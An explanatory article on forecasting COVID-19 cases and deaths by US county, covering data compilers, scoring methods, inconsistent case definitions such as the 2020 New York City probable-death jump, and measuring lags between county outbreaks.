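# County-level COVID-19 forecasting in the United States: data consistency, lagged spread between counties and local policy

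## What is a county-level COVID-19 forecast, and why make one?

A county-level COVID-19 forecast predicts how many cases or deaths one US county will record over the coming days or weeks. Counties are the main administrative division below the state. There are 3,143 of them, including equivalents such as Louisiana's parishes and Alaska's boroughs, and they range from rural counties with a few hundred residents to Los Angeles County with some ten million. In the spring of 2020, most forecasters worked on whole nations or states. A few worked on counties and argued that the smaller unit was better to predict and more useful to act on.

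County-level forecasts can show differences within New York City that a single citywide figure would hide, because each of the five boroughs is a county. *Latest COVID-19 Projections Point to Spring Peak*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, gives estimates from April 20, 2020. They projected that demand for critical-care beds in Queens would exceed capacity until early May, even with the most intensive hospital response modeled, while Manhattan would have enough beds for cases among its residents.

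### Who assembled the county counts

A forecasting model needs past case counts to learn from, and in early 2020 no federal agency published them by county. The New York Times started its own count in late January for that reason, according to the announcement reposted in *The New York Times Releases Its Dataset of U.S. Confirmed Coronavirus Cases* (Price, 2020). By March 27, when the newspaper released its data, its team had grown from a handful of correspondents to several dozen people, including student journalists from three universities, and had tracked more than 85,000 cases (The New York Times, 2020).

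State health departments did not explain on their websites where their COVID-19 figures came from, but Clarkson (2023), in *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States*, thinks laboratories, clinics and hospitals probably reported to local health departments, which then sent the data to the state. Clarkson surveyed 111 dashboards, beginning in August 2020, and all 84 of the state-focused ones gave county figures. But through the fall of 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published case counts only by state, so anyone who wanted a county map of the whole country had to rely on a non-federal group that gathered the numbers from state and local sources. Even the CDC's own county tracker credited USAFacts, a nonprofit that compiles government data.

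Johns Hopkins University ran perhaps the best-known dashboard. By July 2020, its team was collecting case reports from more than 3,500 locations worldwide and updating hourly, using software to scrape websites and people to validate sources by hand, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*. Its U.S. data came partly from other compilers, including 1Point3Acres, a volunteer group founded by first-generation Chinese immigrants. Clarkson calls the Johns Hopkins center "an aggregator of aggregators". Another group, Broadstreet, had about 120 volunteers from university public health and related departments. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* reports that they entered state and county totals into Google Sheets every day from March 16, 2020.

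These compilers did not all count in the same way. USAFacts assigned each patient to the county of residence. *Spatial-temporal differences of COVID-19 vaccinations in the U.S* explains that USAFacts used the websites of all 58 counties in California and all 254 in Texas, because the state websites lacked accurate county figures. The Times counted patients where they received treatment, as *CovidCounties is an interactive real time tracker of the COVID19 pandemic* notes, and combined the five New York boroughs. Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020), in *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, built their forecasts on USAFacts because they wanted separate figures for the boroughs. When they compared the two series, they found that no more than 30 counties differed by over five deaths on any given day, though in a few cases the gap exceeded 100. Both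 compilers copied from state and local agencies, so one would expect their figures to agree closely whatever the quality of the underlying counts.

### Targets, horizons and scores

The target of a forecast is the quantity it predicts. This can be a cumulative count, which is the running total since the epidemic began, or an incident count, which is the number of new cases or deaths in one day or week. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast predicts. Altieri and colleagues predicted cumulative deaths up to 14 days ahead. They preferred deaths to cases because some counties had tested far more people than others, which made recorded cases hard to compare. In *Spatiotemporal Dynamics, Nowcasting and Forecasting of COVID-19 in the United States*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) predicted daily infections and deaths in the short term and totals for the next three months.

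*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang et al., 2022) distinguishes forecasts from projections. A forecast is an unconditional estimate of a number that will later be observed, so anyone can check it. A projection estimates the outcome under an assumption, such as residents cutting their social contacts by 30%. If they cut them by only 15%, an inaccurate projection does not show that the model was wrong.

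The usual way to check a point forecast is the percentage error: the gap between forecast and outcome, as a percentage of the outcome. Averaged over many forecasts, this gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Many forecasts also come with an interval, and coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside it. Good 95% intervals have coverage near 95%. Here are three invented counties with 14-day forecasts of cumulative deaths:

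| County | Deaths on forecast day | Forecast | Deaths 14 days later | Error | 95% interval | Outcome inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 54 | 60 | 10% | 51–63 | yes |
| B | 8 | 12 | 10 | 20% | 9–15 | yes |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 2–3 | no |

The MAPE is (10 + 20 + 50) / 3, or about 27%. County C contributes the most to it, with a miss of two deaths, while county A contributes the least, with a miss of six. Coverage is two out of three, or 67%, well below 95%, but three outcomes are too few to judge the intervals.

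The percentage error depends heavily on whether the forecast is scored on cumulative or incident deaths. County A already had 50 deaths on the day of the forecast, so the forecaster in effect predicted four new deaths, and ten occurred. The error is 10% for cumulative deaths but 60% for incident deaths. Percentage errors for the two counts are therefore not comparable, and cumulative ones tend to look better as an epidemic goes on.

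Coverage has a weakness of its own, since a forecaster can always raise it by widening the intervals. The weighted interval score (WIS) deals with this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a single interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it does so. A 95% interval has α = 0.05, so each unit of miss costs 40. County A scores 12, the bare width of its interval. County C scores 1 for width and 40 for missing by one death, 41 in all. The WIS combines several such intervals with the error of the median forecast. With K intervals it is

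WIS = [½ × |outcome − median| + Σ (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals, each with its own α. Lower is better. The result is in cases or deaths, not percentages, so populous counties weigh heavily in any plain average.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple forecast for comparison. The usual baseline uses the most recent weekly count as its prediction.

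### From state models to county forecasts

State models dominated in the spring of 2020. On March 25, the Alaskan radio station KCAW reported in *Sitka legislator teams up to develop national coronavirus model* (2020) that a new website, CovidActNow, had state-by-state projections and would soon add counties. A day later, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington published *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), with daily estimates for each state over the next four months. *Modeling COVID-19 Latent Prevalence to Assess a Public Health Intervention*, which includes projections for North Carolina, mentions many models for the country and far fewer with localized results.

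Wang and colleagues posted their county forecast in April 2020, before Altieri and colleagues submitted theirs on May 16, so Wang and colleagues should be credited with the earlier paper. Altieri and colleagues knew of no concurrent work when they submitted, and say that to the best of their knowledge they published the first county forecast.

County projections go back further still. Columbia University's *County Level Estimates of When Hospital Capacity will be Overwhelmed* (2020), posted on March 31, mapped the counties where patients would exceed hospital capacity within 28 days of March 24. The maps assumed no social distancing and covered three levels of hospital response, so they are projections in the sense above. According to *Modeling COVID-19 Latent Prevalence to Assess a Public Health Intervention*, the Columbia team warned that it had designed the model to capture national trends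 and that readers should take local results as broad estimates. PolicyLab, a research center at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, followed on April 22 with a model of 211 counties that had ongoing outbreaks. Its *Updated Model Projects County-level COVID-19 Spread with Multiple Reopening Scenarios* (2020) soon added results for different dates and speeds of reopening.

Forecasts were hard to compare because so many groups published them in so many formats. In early April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with the CDC. Teams submitted forecasts to the Hub in a fixed format, and the Hub time-stamped them so that anyone could verify when a forecast had become public. Teams later updated some forecasts, but the earlier versions remained retrievable. Every week the Hub also combined the submissions into a single ensemble forecast,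 and from May it ran its own baseline of the kind described above.

At first the Hub took forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations for states and the nation. In July 2020 it added county forecasts, but only of weekly new cases, so its large record of county forecasts doesn't include deaths, the target that Altieri and colleagues had chosen. Cramer and colleagues explain that the Hub limited case forecasts because they covered more than 3,000 locations. Teams could forecast cases up to eight weeks ahead, compared with 20 for weekly deaths, and described their uncertainty with seven quantiles (a median and three intervals), compared with up to 23 for other targets. In September 2021 the main ensemble dropped case forecasts beyond one week because they had proved unreliable, and in December 2021 the CDC stopped publicizing case forecasts altogether.

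### The argument for counties

The case for forecasting COVID-19 by county rests on three claims, any one of which could be true even if the other two were false.

One argument for county-level forecasts is that counting is more consistent within a county than across a state or the country. A case definition is the written rule for deciding which patients count as cases or deaths of a disease. If one local health department applies the same definition and reporting routine throughout a county, a rise in the county's numbers probably reflects the epidemic. A state or national total combines counts from many departments, and may jump when one of them changes its practice. Of the arguments for county-level forecasts, this one has the fewest identifiable advocates, and county modelers seem to have relied on it only lightly, if at all. Altieri and colleagues discuss data quality at length, but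 they list faults in the county series, such as undercounted deaths, late corrections and low totals on Sundays and Mondays. Song, Clemente and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained forecasting of COVID-19 trends at the county level*, do object to state and national data, but on grounds of size and detail.

The claim about lags is that outbreaks reach counties at different times, so one county's counts today can help predict another's next week. Wang and colleagues come close to this claim. They assume that a county's new cases depend partly on the characteristics of surrounding areas, not just its own, and their equation lets the strength of transmission vary with the county's location. Altieri and colleagues are more direct, and use the recorded cases and deaths of neighboring counties in one of their predictors. The lag is essential for forecasting because when two counties' outbreaks rise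 on the same day, neither rise can help predict the other, however similar they are.

Local policy is a reason to forecast by county, both because it can affect how the disease spreads and because local officials can use the forecasts to set it. *Stanford Medicine Engineering Partnership Launches an Interactive Model to Facilitate COVID-19 Response* (2020) attributes important differences in spread to policies that varied widely across states and counties. PolicyLab's *County-level Projections of COVID-19 Transmission in the United States* (2021) criticizes models for large areas, many of which took a single reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) from national data and did not directly include social distancing. Local officials also want forecasts for the places they govern when they make decisions like that of the assembly of Sitka, an Alaskan borough, which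 passed its own shelter-in-place ordinance on March 24, 2020. Altieri and colleagues meant their forecasts to help with such decisions, including whether a county should reopen. The nonprofit Response4Life also used their forecasts to work out which hospitals needed medical supplies.

Modelers give a fourth reason, which is that counties supply more data for their methods. A hundred days of data make 5,000 daily observations for 50 states and 314,300 for 3,143 counties. Altieri and colleagues used pooling in several of their predictors, which means they fitted one model to many counties at once. Pooling lets the forecast for a county with a short history draw on data from counties where the outbreak began earlier. The amount of data matters more for deep learning, the family of methods that includes the neural network Song and colleagues trained on county data. They argue that deep learning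 works well only with large datasets, and that most COVID-19 models had used only national or state figures, which limited both the amount of data and the detail of the results.

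## Are county counts more consistent than state and national counts?

The claim that county counts are more consistent starts with the many separate counts that make up a national total. According to CDC, 60 jurisdictions reported cases to it, with New York City reporting separately from the rest of New York State. Each jurisdiction had its own case definition, tested a different share of its residents and published on its own schedule.

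A county's count usually passes through only one local health department and one state department. As long as neither changes its practice and testing holds steady, a forecaster can extend the recent trend without worrying that it comes from reporting in another state. Counties have a smaller advantage over states than over the nation, because a state total combines counts from many local departments but usually under one state rule.

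### Consistency over time and comparability between counties

The argument needs each county's count to be consistent over time, but it doesn't need counts to be comparable between counties. Suppose county A detects a fifth of its infections every week and county B detects half. If both record 100 cases, county A has 500 infections and county B has 200, so recorded cases are a poor guide to which county is worse off. But each county's count still doubles when its infections double, which is what a forecast of recorded cases requires.

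Counts can also be comparable between counties without being consistent over time. If every county adopted a new case definition on the same day, comparisons between counties would remain fair, but every county's count would jump.

Comparability matters when forecasters pool data across counties. A pooled model based on how fast counts grow can still work when counties detect different shares of their infections, as long as each county's share stays roughly constant. A model based on the level of the counts, such as one in which outbreaks slow after a certain number of cases per resident, will produce inaccurate forecasts because the same count represents different numbers of infections in different counties.

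### How the case definition changed

In the first weeks of the US epidemic, health departments counted only laboratory-confirmed cases by default. On April 5, 2020, the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which advises states on which diseases to track and how, proposed a common rule. Its *Standardized surveillance case definition and national notification for 2019 novel coronavirus disease* defines a case as confirmed if a molecular test detected the virus's genetic material, sets criteria for probable cases, and recommends that published counts include both.

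Four months later the council revised the rule. It had received comments from its members, and regulators had by then authorized antigen tests, which detect proteins of the virus, and antibody tests, which detect the body's response to it. CDC's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) 2020 Interim Case Definition* (2020) gives the new version, dated August 5. For patients without a molecular test, the two versions compare as follows:

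| Evidence | April 5 version | August 5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and exposure | probable | probable, with a narrower meaning of exposure |
| Positive antigen test alone | neither confirmed nor probable | probable |
| Positive antibody test and either symptoms or exposure | probable | suspect (a new category) |
| Death certificate listing COVID-19 | probable | probable |

The number of people who qualified as probable cases depended heavily on how exposure was defined. In April, living in an area with sustained transmission counted as exposure, and a cough was a sufficient symptom if no other diagnosis was more likely. Read literally, this definition made almost any untested New Yorker with an unexplained cough a probable case. The August version no longer counted residence or travel as exposure, but it still counted close contact with a case and membership in a group that officials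 had identified as at risk. Another definition followed in 2021.

CDC says such definitions are meant to let officials "classify and count cases consistently across reporting jurisdictions". It included probable cases and deaths in its own totals from April 14, 2020, but reporting was voluntary. *CDC wants states to count ‘probable’ coronavirus cases and deaths* (2020), a Washington Post review published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found in early June that at least 24 states were not following the guidance, including California, Florida, New York and North Carolina. Officials in North Carolina thought the definition of a probable case was too broad and distrusted antibody tests. Seventeen states said they reported both kinds of count on their websites and to the CDC.

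Some states had two totals at once because they tracked probable cases or deaths without publishing them. Illinois reported about 185 probable deaths to the CDC but left them out of the roughly 5,700 deaths on its website, because it feared that the public would think it was inflating the number. Georgia had tracked 1,658 probable cases by late May without publishing them or sending them to the CDC. Ohio had started disclosing probable cases in early April, while Michigan waited until June 5 and then added more than 5,000 cases and 200 deaths to its totals.

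States still counted probable cases differently well after the summer. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort at The Atlantic that compiled state figures, explained in its *Data Definitions* that some states used the August definition, some the April one and some their own, while others reported no probable cases. *How Probable Cases Changed Through the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), a summary by one of the project's contributors, adds that many states changed their definition over time. It also says, wrongly, that there was no official definition for most of 2020. The council's statement of April 5 had provided one, but states differed because they were free to ignore it.

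Texas added probable cases to its dashboard only in December 2020. In Texas Department of State Health Services' *Texas Adds Probable Cases, Antigen Test Positivity Rate to Data Dashboard* (2020), the state's health commissioner attributed the change to the growing use of antigen tests. Such a shift in testing can make counts inconsistent even when the definition of a case stays fixed. If a county counts only confirmed cases and its residents gradually switch from molecular to antigen tests, the county will miss a growing share of infections. Its count will flatten or fall too early, without a sudden jump that would alert a forecaster to the change.

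California is one of the better examples in favor of county counts. The statewide table in the California Department of Public Health's *COVID-19 Probable Cases* left out probable cases from San Diego County, so the state figure did not cover the whole state. But the same dataset also shows that a state's decision can affect county counts. On February 16, 2022, the state excluded 17,467 cases based on at-home tests, citing the national guidelines, according to *COVID-19 Probable Cases (ARCHIVED)*.

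### What one state's change does to the counts

Suppose two counties, A and B, are in different states, and each has 100 confirmed and 20 probable cases. At first, both states count only confirmed cases. Then county A's state starts counting probable cases too, and county B's state does the same some weeks later. To isolate the effect of these changes, assume no one is infected in the meantime.

| | At first | After state A's change | After state B's change |
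|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| County B | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 220 | 240 |

After state A's change, county A appears to have 20% more cases than county B, although their outbreaks are identical. County B's series is unaffected, so a forecaster working on it doesn't need to know about the change in state A. The total has risen by 10% and will rise again when state B makes the same change. The total therefore has two reporting breaks while each county has one, and in this sense county counts are more consistent than the total.

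However, the break in county A is twice as large, in percentage terms, as the break in the total. The effect is greater in daily counts. If county A had been adding five confirmed cases a day, it records at least 25 on the day of the change, which looks like an explosive outbreak. If the total covered fifty such counties, each in a different state, one state's change would raise it by only 0.4%. Combined counts therefore have more breaks than county counts, but each break is smaller in percentage terms.

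It isn't obvious whether one large jump or many small ones are worse for a forecaster. A 20% jump in one county badly distorts the forecast, but it is easy to see, and the health department can probably explain it. If fifty states change their rules on fifty different days, the national total rises by 20% gradually, which looks like a slowly growing epidemic. A careful forecaster might prefer the single large jump, but an automatic system that updates thousands of county forecasts every morning, with no one checking each of them, would probably do better with the small ones.

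### The New York jump of April 14, 2020

New York City is the main counterexample to the county argument. Its health department began publishing probable deaths on April 14, 2020. New York City's *Confirmed and Probable COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) gives 6,589 confirmed and 3,778 probable deaths through April 13. A resident's death was confirmed if they had a positive laboratory test, and probable if they had no known positive test but their death certificate listed COVID-19 or an equivalent as a cause.

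These 3,778 people had died over the 34 days since March 11, about 111 a day. Adding them all to the running total on the day of the announcement raised it by 57%. Deaths at home made up 22% of the probable deaths added under the new rule, compared with 2% of the confirmed deaths whose location was known. The increase also differed among the city's five counties. KFF Health News' *New York City’s Death Toll Jumps By More Than 3,700* cites a report that Brooklyn residents accounted for the most probable deaths, followed by residents of Queens and the Bronx.

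An invented county shows how a change in counting can distort a forecast. Its cumulative deaths grow by 3% a day, and at the end of one week a change in counting also raises the total by half, to 1,500. If growth continues at 3%, the county will have 1,500 × 1.03^14, or about 2,270 deaths, two weeks later. But a forecaster who measures growth over the past seven days will find that the total has multiplied by 1.03^7 × 1.5, which is growth of 9.1% a day. Extending that rate for 14 days gives a forecast of about 5,100 deaths, because it repeats the one-time jump in each of the two weeks. The forecasts recover once the jump is more than seven days old and drops out of the measurement.

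Much the same thing happened to Altieri and colleagues' forecast, which blended linear and exponential extrapolations. It greatly overpredicted deaths in New York, and its error peaked exactly one horizon after the jump, on April 21 for seven-day forecasts, April 24 for ten-day forecasts and April 28 for 14-day forecasts. On April 28, the average 14-day error across all counties with at least ten deaths was 91.9 deaths. Removing the jump by hand reduced it to 29.5.

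The jump therefore accounted for about two-thirds of that day's error and put April 28 among the worst tenth of days for the 14-day forecasts from March 22 to June 20. Without it, the error would have been fairly ordinary, since the median over that period was 22.5 deaths. The average includes hundreds of counties, most of them far from New York, so the errors in the city's own counties must have been many times larger than 91.9.

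Altieri and colleagues attribute the addition to the state of New York, but the city made it. Worldometer, a website that compiles official figures, reports in *COVID-19 Coronavirus / April 14 Change in US Data* that the state's website still left out the city's probable deaths the next day, and that state officials then explained why they had decided not to add them. This makes the example stronger evidence against the claim that county counts are the most consistent, because the break began with a local health department and the state's published total was, for the time being, steadier than the city's.

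New York was an extreme case, but Suffolk County, on Long Island, also had a sudden rise in cumulative deaths on May 5 that distorted its forecasts. When Altieri and colleagues looked at the counties where their prediction intervals most often missed, they usually found a sharp jump in recorded deaths, possibly from a recording error or a backlog. They considered modeling such jumps beyond the scope of their work.

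A forecaster who knows about a jump can correct for it, which is how the figure of 29.5 came about. The New York Times later published a list of days with anomalous data and left those days out of its averages. But a forecaster in mid-April had to decide within a day how to spread 3,778 deaths over the previous month and across five counties. Someone who waited for a clean series would have had no forecast when hospitals most needed one.

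### How far the compilers disagreed

A county's series also depends on the organization that compiled it. According to OpenNews' *A comparison of four major COVID-19 data sources* (2020), Johns Hopkins included probable cases and deaths from April 14, USAFacts from April 28 and The New York Times from May 6. The same change in New York could therefore disrupt a forecast on any of three dates, depending on which dataset the forecaster used. Altieri and colleagues give April 14 as the starting date for both USAFacts and The Times, most likely because they downloaded their data in June, after the compilers had revised the counts for earlier days. If so, their test shows how such a jump affects a forecast, but perhaps not when it would have affected someone using USAFacts at the time.

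Organizations that compiled the counts could also create breaks in them. In The Times's data, deaths in New York City jumped on April 6 because the newspaper switched its source from the city to the state. Two days later, it began to assign deaths throughout New York State to the county where the person died instead of the county where they had lived. Such a change would move deaths from neighboring counties to a county with a large hospital but hardly alter the state total, and no national definition could have prevented it.

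County boundaries caused further disagreement. Kansas City, Missouri, extends into four counties. USAFacts assigned all of the city's cases and deaths to Jackson County, while The Times listed the city separately and included only cases and deaths outside it in the four counties' totals. On June 25, 2020, The Times also began listing Joplin, Missouri, separately and excluding its cases from the totals of the two counties it straddles. Patients whose county a state had not yet identified were counted as "Unknown" and assigned to a county later, and officials sometimes reassigned patients from one county to another without explanation.

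At any time, USAFacts and The Times differed by more than five deaths in at most 30 counties, or 1% of the total, partly because most counties had few deaths to count. More than 70% had recorded two deaths or fewer by May 1, so their two series could hardly differ by more than five. A gap of this size was plausible in fewer than 950 counties, and 30 is more than 3% of those. The largest gaps, of over 100 deaths, must have been in counties with big outbreaks, which matter most to a forecaster.

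OpenNews compared four sources, including the COVID Tracking Project, and found that they showed similar national trends but that individual figures could vary when broken down by state or county. National case totals still differed by thousands on a given day, largely because the compilers updated at different hours. These differences disappear by the next day, but a disagreement about which county a patient belongs to can last. *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources with Anomaly Detection* (2020), which covers the same four sources, lists the faults its team often had to repair: violations of the expected order, such as a falling cumulative total, abnormal days or periods, and reporting delays.

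### Revisions and the Washington State corrections

Health departments also corrected their past figures. Altieri and colleagues found revisions to the death counts of only 2.1% of counties, or around 65, up to June 21, 2020. These produced 2,100 revised daily values, because correcting a cumulative count changes the total for every day after it. Almost half of the revisions came one day after the original figure. Only 582 changed the count by more than two deaths, and 354 of these, or 61%, raised it. Of the 61 revisions that exceeded 200 deaths, 57 increased the count.

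This low revision rate is a poor measure of how often reporting breaks occurred. A department that starts counting probable deaths without changing its earlier figures creates a break but makes no revisions. If it goes back and assigns each death to the day it happened, it makes many revisions and removes the break. So a county with no revisions may have a less consistent series than one with dozens.

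The four largest downward revisions were all in Washington State. Until June 2020, Washington counted anyone who died after testing positive as a COVID-19 death, whatever the cause. *Department of Health admits to numbers error* (The Islands' Sounder, 2020) reports the state health department's announcement that it would remove deaths unrelated to the disease. Altieri and colleagues connect the four revisions with news reports that the state had admitted errors. But each revision was of more than 200 deaths, and *Washington state is adjusting how it counts COVID-19 deaths* (The Daily World) reports that the state's total had by then fallen on only two days, by five on June 16 and by 39 on July 12. Some other mistake, by a local agency or by the compiler, seems a likelier cause of most of the difference.

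Washington changed its practice again in July, when it began to classify the deaths of people with COVID-19 as confirmed, suspect, pending or unrelated. In December it stopped assuming that COVID-19 was the cause if the positive test was more than 28 days before the death; the limit had been 60 days. Washington State Department of Health's *Department of Health improves how it reports COVID-19 deaths* (2020) explains that 214 deaths would come off the dashboard at first, and that about 152 would probably return within two weeks or so, after investigation. Anyone forecasting deaths for a Washington county that month faced a fall and then a rise in reported deaths that didn't reflect changes in how many people were dying.

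Each of these changes affected every county in Washington at once, so a forecaster could not avoid them by using county counts instead of state counts. Other breaks affected only one county. On September 25, 2020, the state reported 486 new cases for Clark County from a backlog, according to its notes in the University of Pittsburgh's *Data Downloads* (2020). Those cases would have distorted the state's total much less than they distorted the county's.

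### Which deaths counted as COVID-19 deaths

Altieri and colleagues forecast deaths partly because testing distorts death counts less than case counts. But a physician, medical examiner or coroner still has to determine the cause of each death. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *COVID-19 Death Data and Resources*, they use their best medical judgment and may write "probable" or "presumed" when the circumstances are compelling. Two certifiers could reasonably disagree about the same untested patient. *Excess death estimates compared with state-reported and observed COVID-19 deaths* (Reichbind, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods of identifying and reporting these deaths also varied between jurisdictions, and that people worried about overcounting as well as undercounting.

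Researchers can check recorded COVID-19 deaths against excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected in normal times. Earlier estimates of excess deaths covered states or the whole nation, so they could not show differences between counties. In *COVID-19 and excess mortality in the United States*, Stokes, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) used county data to estimate excess deaths and examined how the share not assigned to COVID-19 varied with counties' social and health characteristics. That share includes both missed COVID-19 deaths and deaths that occurred because the pandemic had interrupted people's medical care.

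Part of the variation probably comes from where people died. *Excess natural-cause deaths in California by cause and setting* estimates that the state had 69,182 excess deaths from natural causes between March 2020 and February 2021, compared with 53,667 deaths with a COVID-19 diagnosis. Nearly half of the excess deaths occurred outside hospitals, where certifiers attributed only 28.6% of them to COVID-19. The other excess deaths rose and fell closely with recorded COVID-19 deaths, which suggests that many of them were undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths.

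The California figures are for the whole state, but they imply that counties would differ in the share of excess deaths they count as COVID-19. Suppose that certifiers attribute all excess deaths in hospitals to COVID-19, and 28.6% of those outside hospitals. In a county where 30% of excess deaths occur outside hospitals, about 79 of every 100 excess deaths will appear in the COVID-19 count. In a county where 70% occur outside hospitals, about 50 will. Two counties with equally deadly epidemics would report very different death tolls, even with the same written definition and equally careful certifiers.

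This undermines comparisons between counties much more than it undermines forecasts. If a county always records half of its COVID-19 deaths, its recorded deaths still grow at the same rate as its actual deaths. Forecasts become less reliable when the recorded share changes. If the share rises from 50% to 75% over a month because more patients receive tests, recorded deaths will rise by half even if the true number of deaths per day stays the same. Testing was scarce in the spring of 2020 and then expanded, so such gradual changes seem likely in many counties, and they would be harder to spot than a jump like New York's.

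### How much of the claim survives

A county's count does seem to have fewer reporting breaks than the national total, because it is affected by the decisions of only one state and one local department. But each break is larger relative to the count, as it was in New York City, and can ruin the forecasts for a week or two. Random noise is also relatively greater in small counts.

There is very little support for the claim that county counts are more consistent than state totals. Michigan, Texas and Washington changed their rules for the whole state, so their counties' definitions were no more consistent than the states' own. County counts also had problems that mostly cancel out in a state total, such as patients being moved from one county's list to another's. San Diego County's own series might have been cleaner than the state's table, which mixed different practices, but such exceptions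 seem too few to support a general preference for county counts. Differences in testing, probable cases and the attribution of deaths also make counties harder to compare with one another.

Most of this evidence consists of individual cases, and the New York jump may get too much weight because it was so large and well documented. A proper test would list every known reporting break in a sample of county, state and national series and measure how much each added to forecast errors at its own level. Until someone does that, consistency is a weak reason to prefer county forecasts to state ones, and anyone using county counts should check them for breaks before fitting a model.

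## How far apart in time were outbreaks in different counties?

Forecasters can use the lag between two counties only if it is long enough relative to the forecast horizon and recurs from wave to wave. A two-day lag adds little to a 14-day forecast, and a three-week lag in one wave doesn't help if the counties switch order in the next.

### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the gap between outbreaks is to compare dates, such as the day of each county's first case, the day it reached a fixed number of cases, or the day its cases peaked. These dates are easy to find, but each depends on a single point on the county's case curve, so one late report can shift it.

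Cross-correlation uses the whole curve. It shifts one county's series against the other's, a day or a week at a time, until the two match best. For counties A and B and a shift of k weeks, the correlation is

r(k) = Σ (A_t − Ā)(B_{t+k} − B̄) / √[Σ (A_t − Ā)² × Σ (B_{t+k} − B̄)²],

where A_t is county A's new cases in week t, Ā and B̄ are averages, and the sums and averages cover only the weeks that still overlap after the shift. The result lies between −1 and 1. The estimated lag is the k with the highest correlation, and a positive k means that county A leads. Here are two invented counties over six weeks:

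| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, county A | 10 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| New cases, county B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

With no shift, the correlation is 0.33. Matching each week in county A with the following week in county B leaves five pairs: 10 and 5, 20 and 10, 60 and 30, 40 and 20, and 20 and 10. County B's count is half of county A's in each pair, so the correlation at a one-week shift, r(1), is exactly 1. A two-week shift gives 0.04, and a one-week shift in the other direction, as if county B led, gives −0.58. The correlation is highest when county B trails county A by one week, so the lag is one week.

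Measuring the lag from dates gives less consistent results for the same two counties. The lag is zero if measured from first cases, since both counties had cases in week 1, and one week if measured between peaks. If an outbreak starts when a county first records 20 cases in a week, the lag is two weeks, because county A's outbreak starts in week 2 and county B's in week 4. Two weeks is too long, because county B has fewer cases and takes longer to reach any fixed number.

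Cross-correlation also becomes less reliable at larger shifts, because fewer weeks are left to compare. In the example, a four-week shift leaves only two pairs of values. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation of −1 is uninformative. Two series that both trend upward will correlate at almost any shift, which is why some researchers use week-to-week changes instead of counts. The method can only find lags within the range it searches. *Network Based Approach Estimating COVID-19 Spread Patterns* (2024) shifts the daily cases of 3,105 US counties by up to 15 days, so it would miss a lag of three weeks.

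### Pairwise lags between Swiss cantons

Coelho, Araújo and Keiser (2022), in *COVID-19 in Switzerland real-time epidemiological analyses powered by EpiGraphHub*, applied cross-correlation to the 26 Swiss cantons, which they liken to US states. For each of the 325 pairs of cantons, they calculated the correlation between daily new cases at every shift from −30 to +30 days. They recorded the highest correlation in one matrix and the shift that produced it, the lag, in another.

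They then grouped the cantons. They defined the distance between two cantons as 1 minus their highest correlation, so two cantons with identical curves ten days apart would have a distance of zero. The groups determined which other cantons' data went into each canton's forecast of hospital admissions.

Coelho and colleagues warn that a lag is not evidence that one canton's outbreak caused another's. They also couldn't correct for delays in testing and reporting, because they didn't know when each patient's symptoms had started. The method gives each pair of cantons a single lag, although the epidemic had several waves. The largest wave dominates the correlation, so if Geneva led Zurich by ten days in a small wave and followed it by ten days in a large one, the method would probably show only that Geneva followed. Coelho and colleagues recommend regrouping the cantons regularly, since the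 best predictors are likely to change.

### From large cities to rural counties

The virus reached most US counties within a few weeks. *Spreading of COVID-19* records confirmed cases in 27 counties in the week of March 4, 2020, and in 2,194 four weeks later. King County, Washington, reported the first case in January, and most of the counties that reported cases soon after were in large metropolitan areas such as Chicago and Los Angeles.

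The New York Times's county data up to September 27, 2020, show the same order. The table gives confidence intervals for the average dates in 1,029 counties in metropolitan areas of two or more counties, 805 counties with smaller cities, and 1,308 rural counties.

| | Multi-county metropolitan areas | Small cities | Rural counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | March 20–21 | March 25–27 | April 14–18 |
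| First death | April 23–29 | May 7–14 | June 15–22 |
| Peak in new cases | July 9–15 | July 12–19 | July 20–26 |
| Peak in new deaths | June 26–July 4 | July 6–14 | July 18–25 |

On average, rural counties had their first case about 27 days after metropolitan ones, and their first death about 53 days after. These gaps are weak evidence that rural epidemics ran behind, because much of the delay would appear even if the epidemic had been equally advanced everywhere. The metropolitan counties had about 223,000 residents on average and the rural ones about 14,000, a ratio of 16. If both have the same number of cases per resident, the rural county needs four more doublings to reach the metropolitan county's count. With cases doubling every three days, that takes 12 days, almost half of the gap in first cases. If deaths doubled only every 13 days, because growth had slowed by then, four doublings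 would take 52 days, almost all of the gap in first deaths.

Peaks are better evidence, because a small county can peak on the same day as a large one. Cases peaked about 11 days later in rural counties than in metropolitan ones, and deaths about 22 days later. The case peaks in metropolitan and small-city counties were too close to distinguish. These averages mix different waves, since New York had its worst weeks in April and much of the South in July. The 11-day gap may exist only because more metropolitan counties had their highest peak in the spring, rather than because any wave took that long to travel from cities to the countryside.

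The data also stop before some counties may have peaked, so the calculation leaves out those whose seven-day average was highest in the last two weeks. *COVID-19 Stats* (2020) shows that incidence rose sharply in September, when it was highest in smaller metropolitan and rural areas, so the calculation probably missed many late rural peaks.

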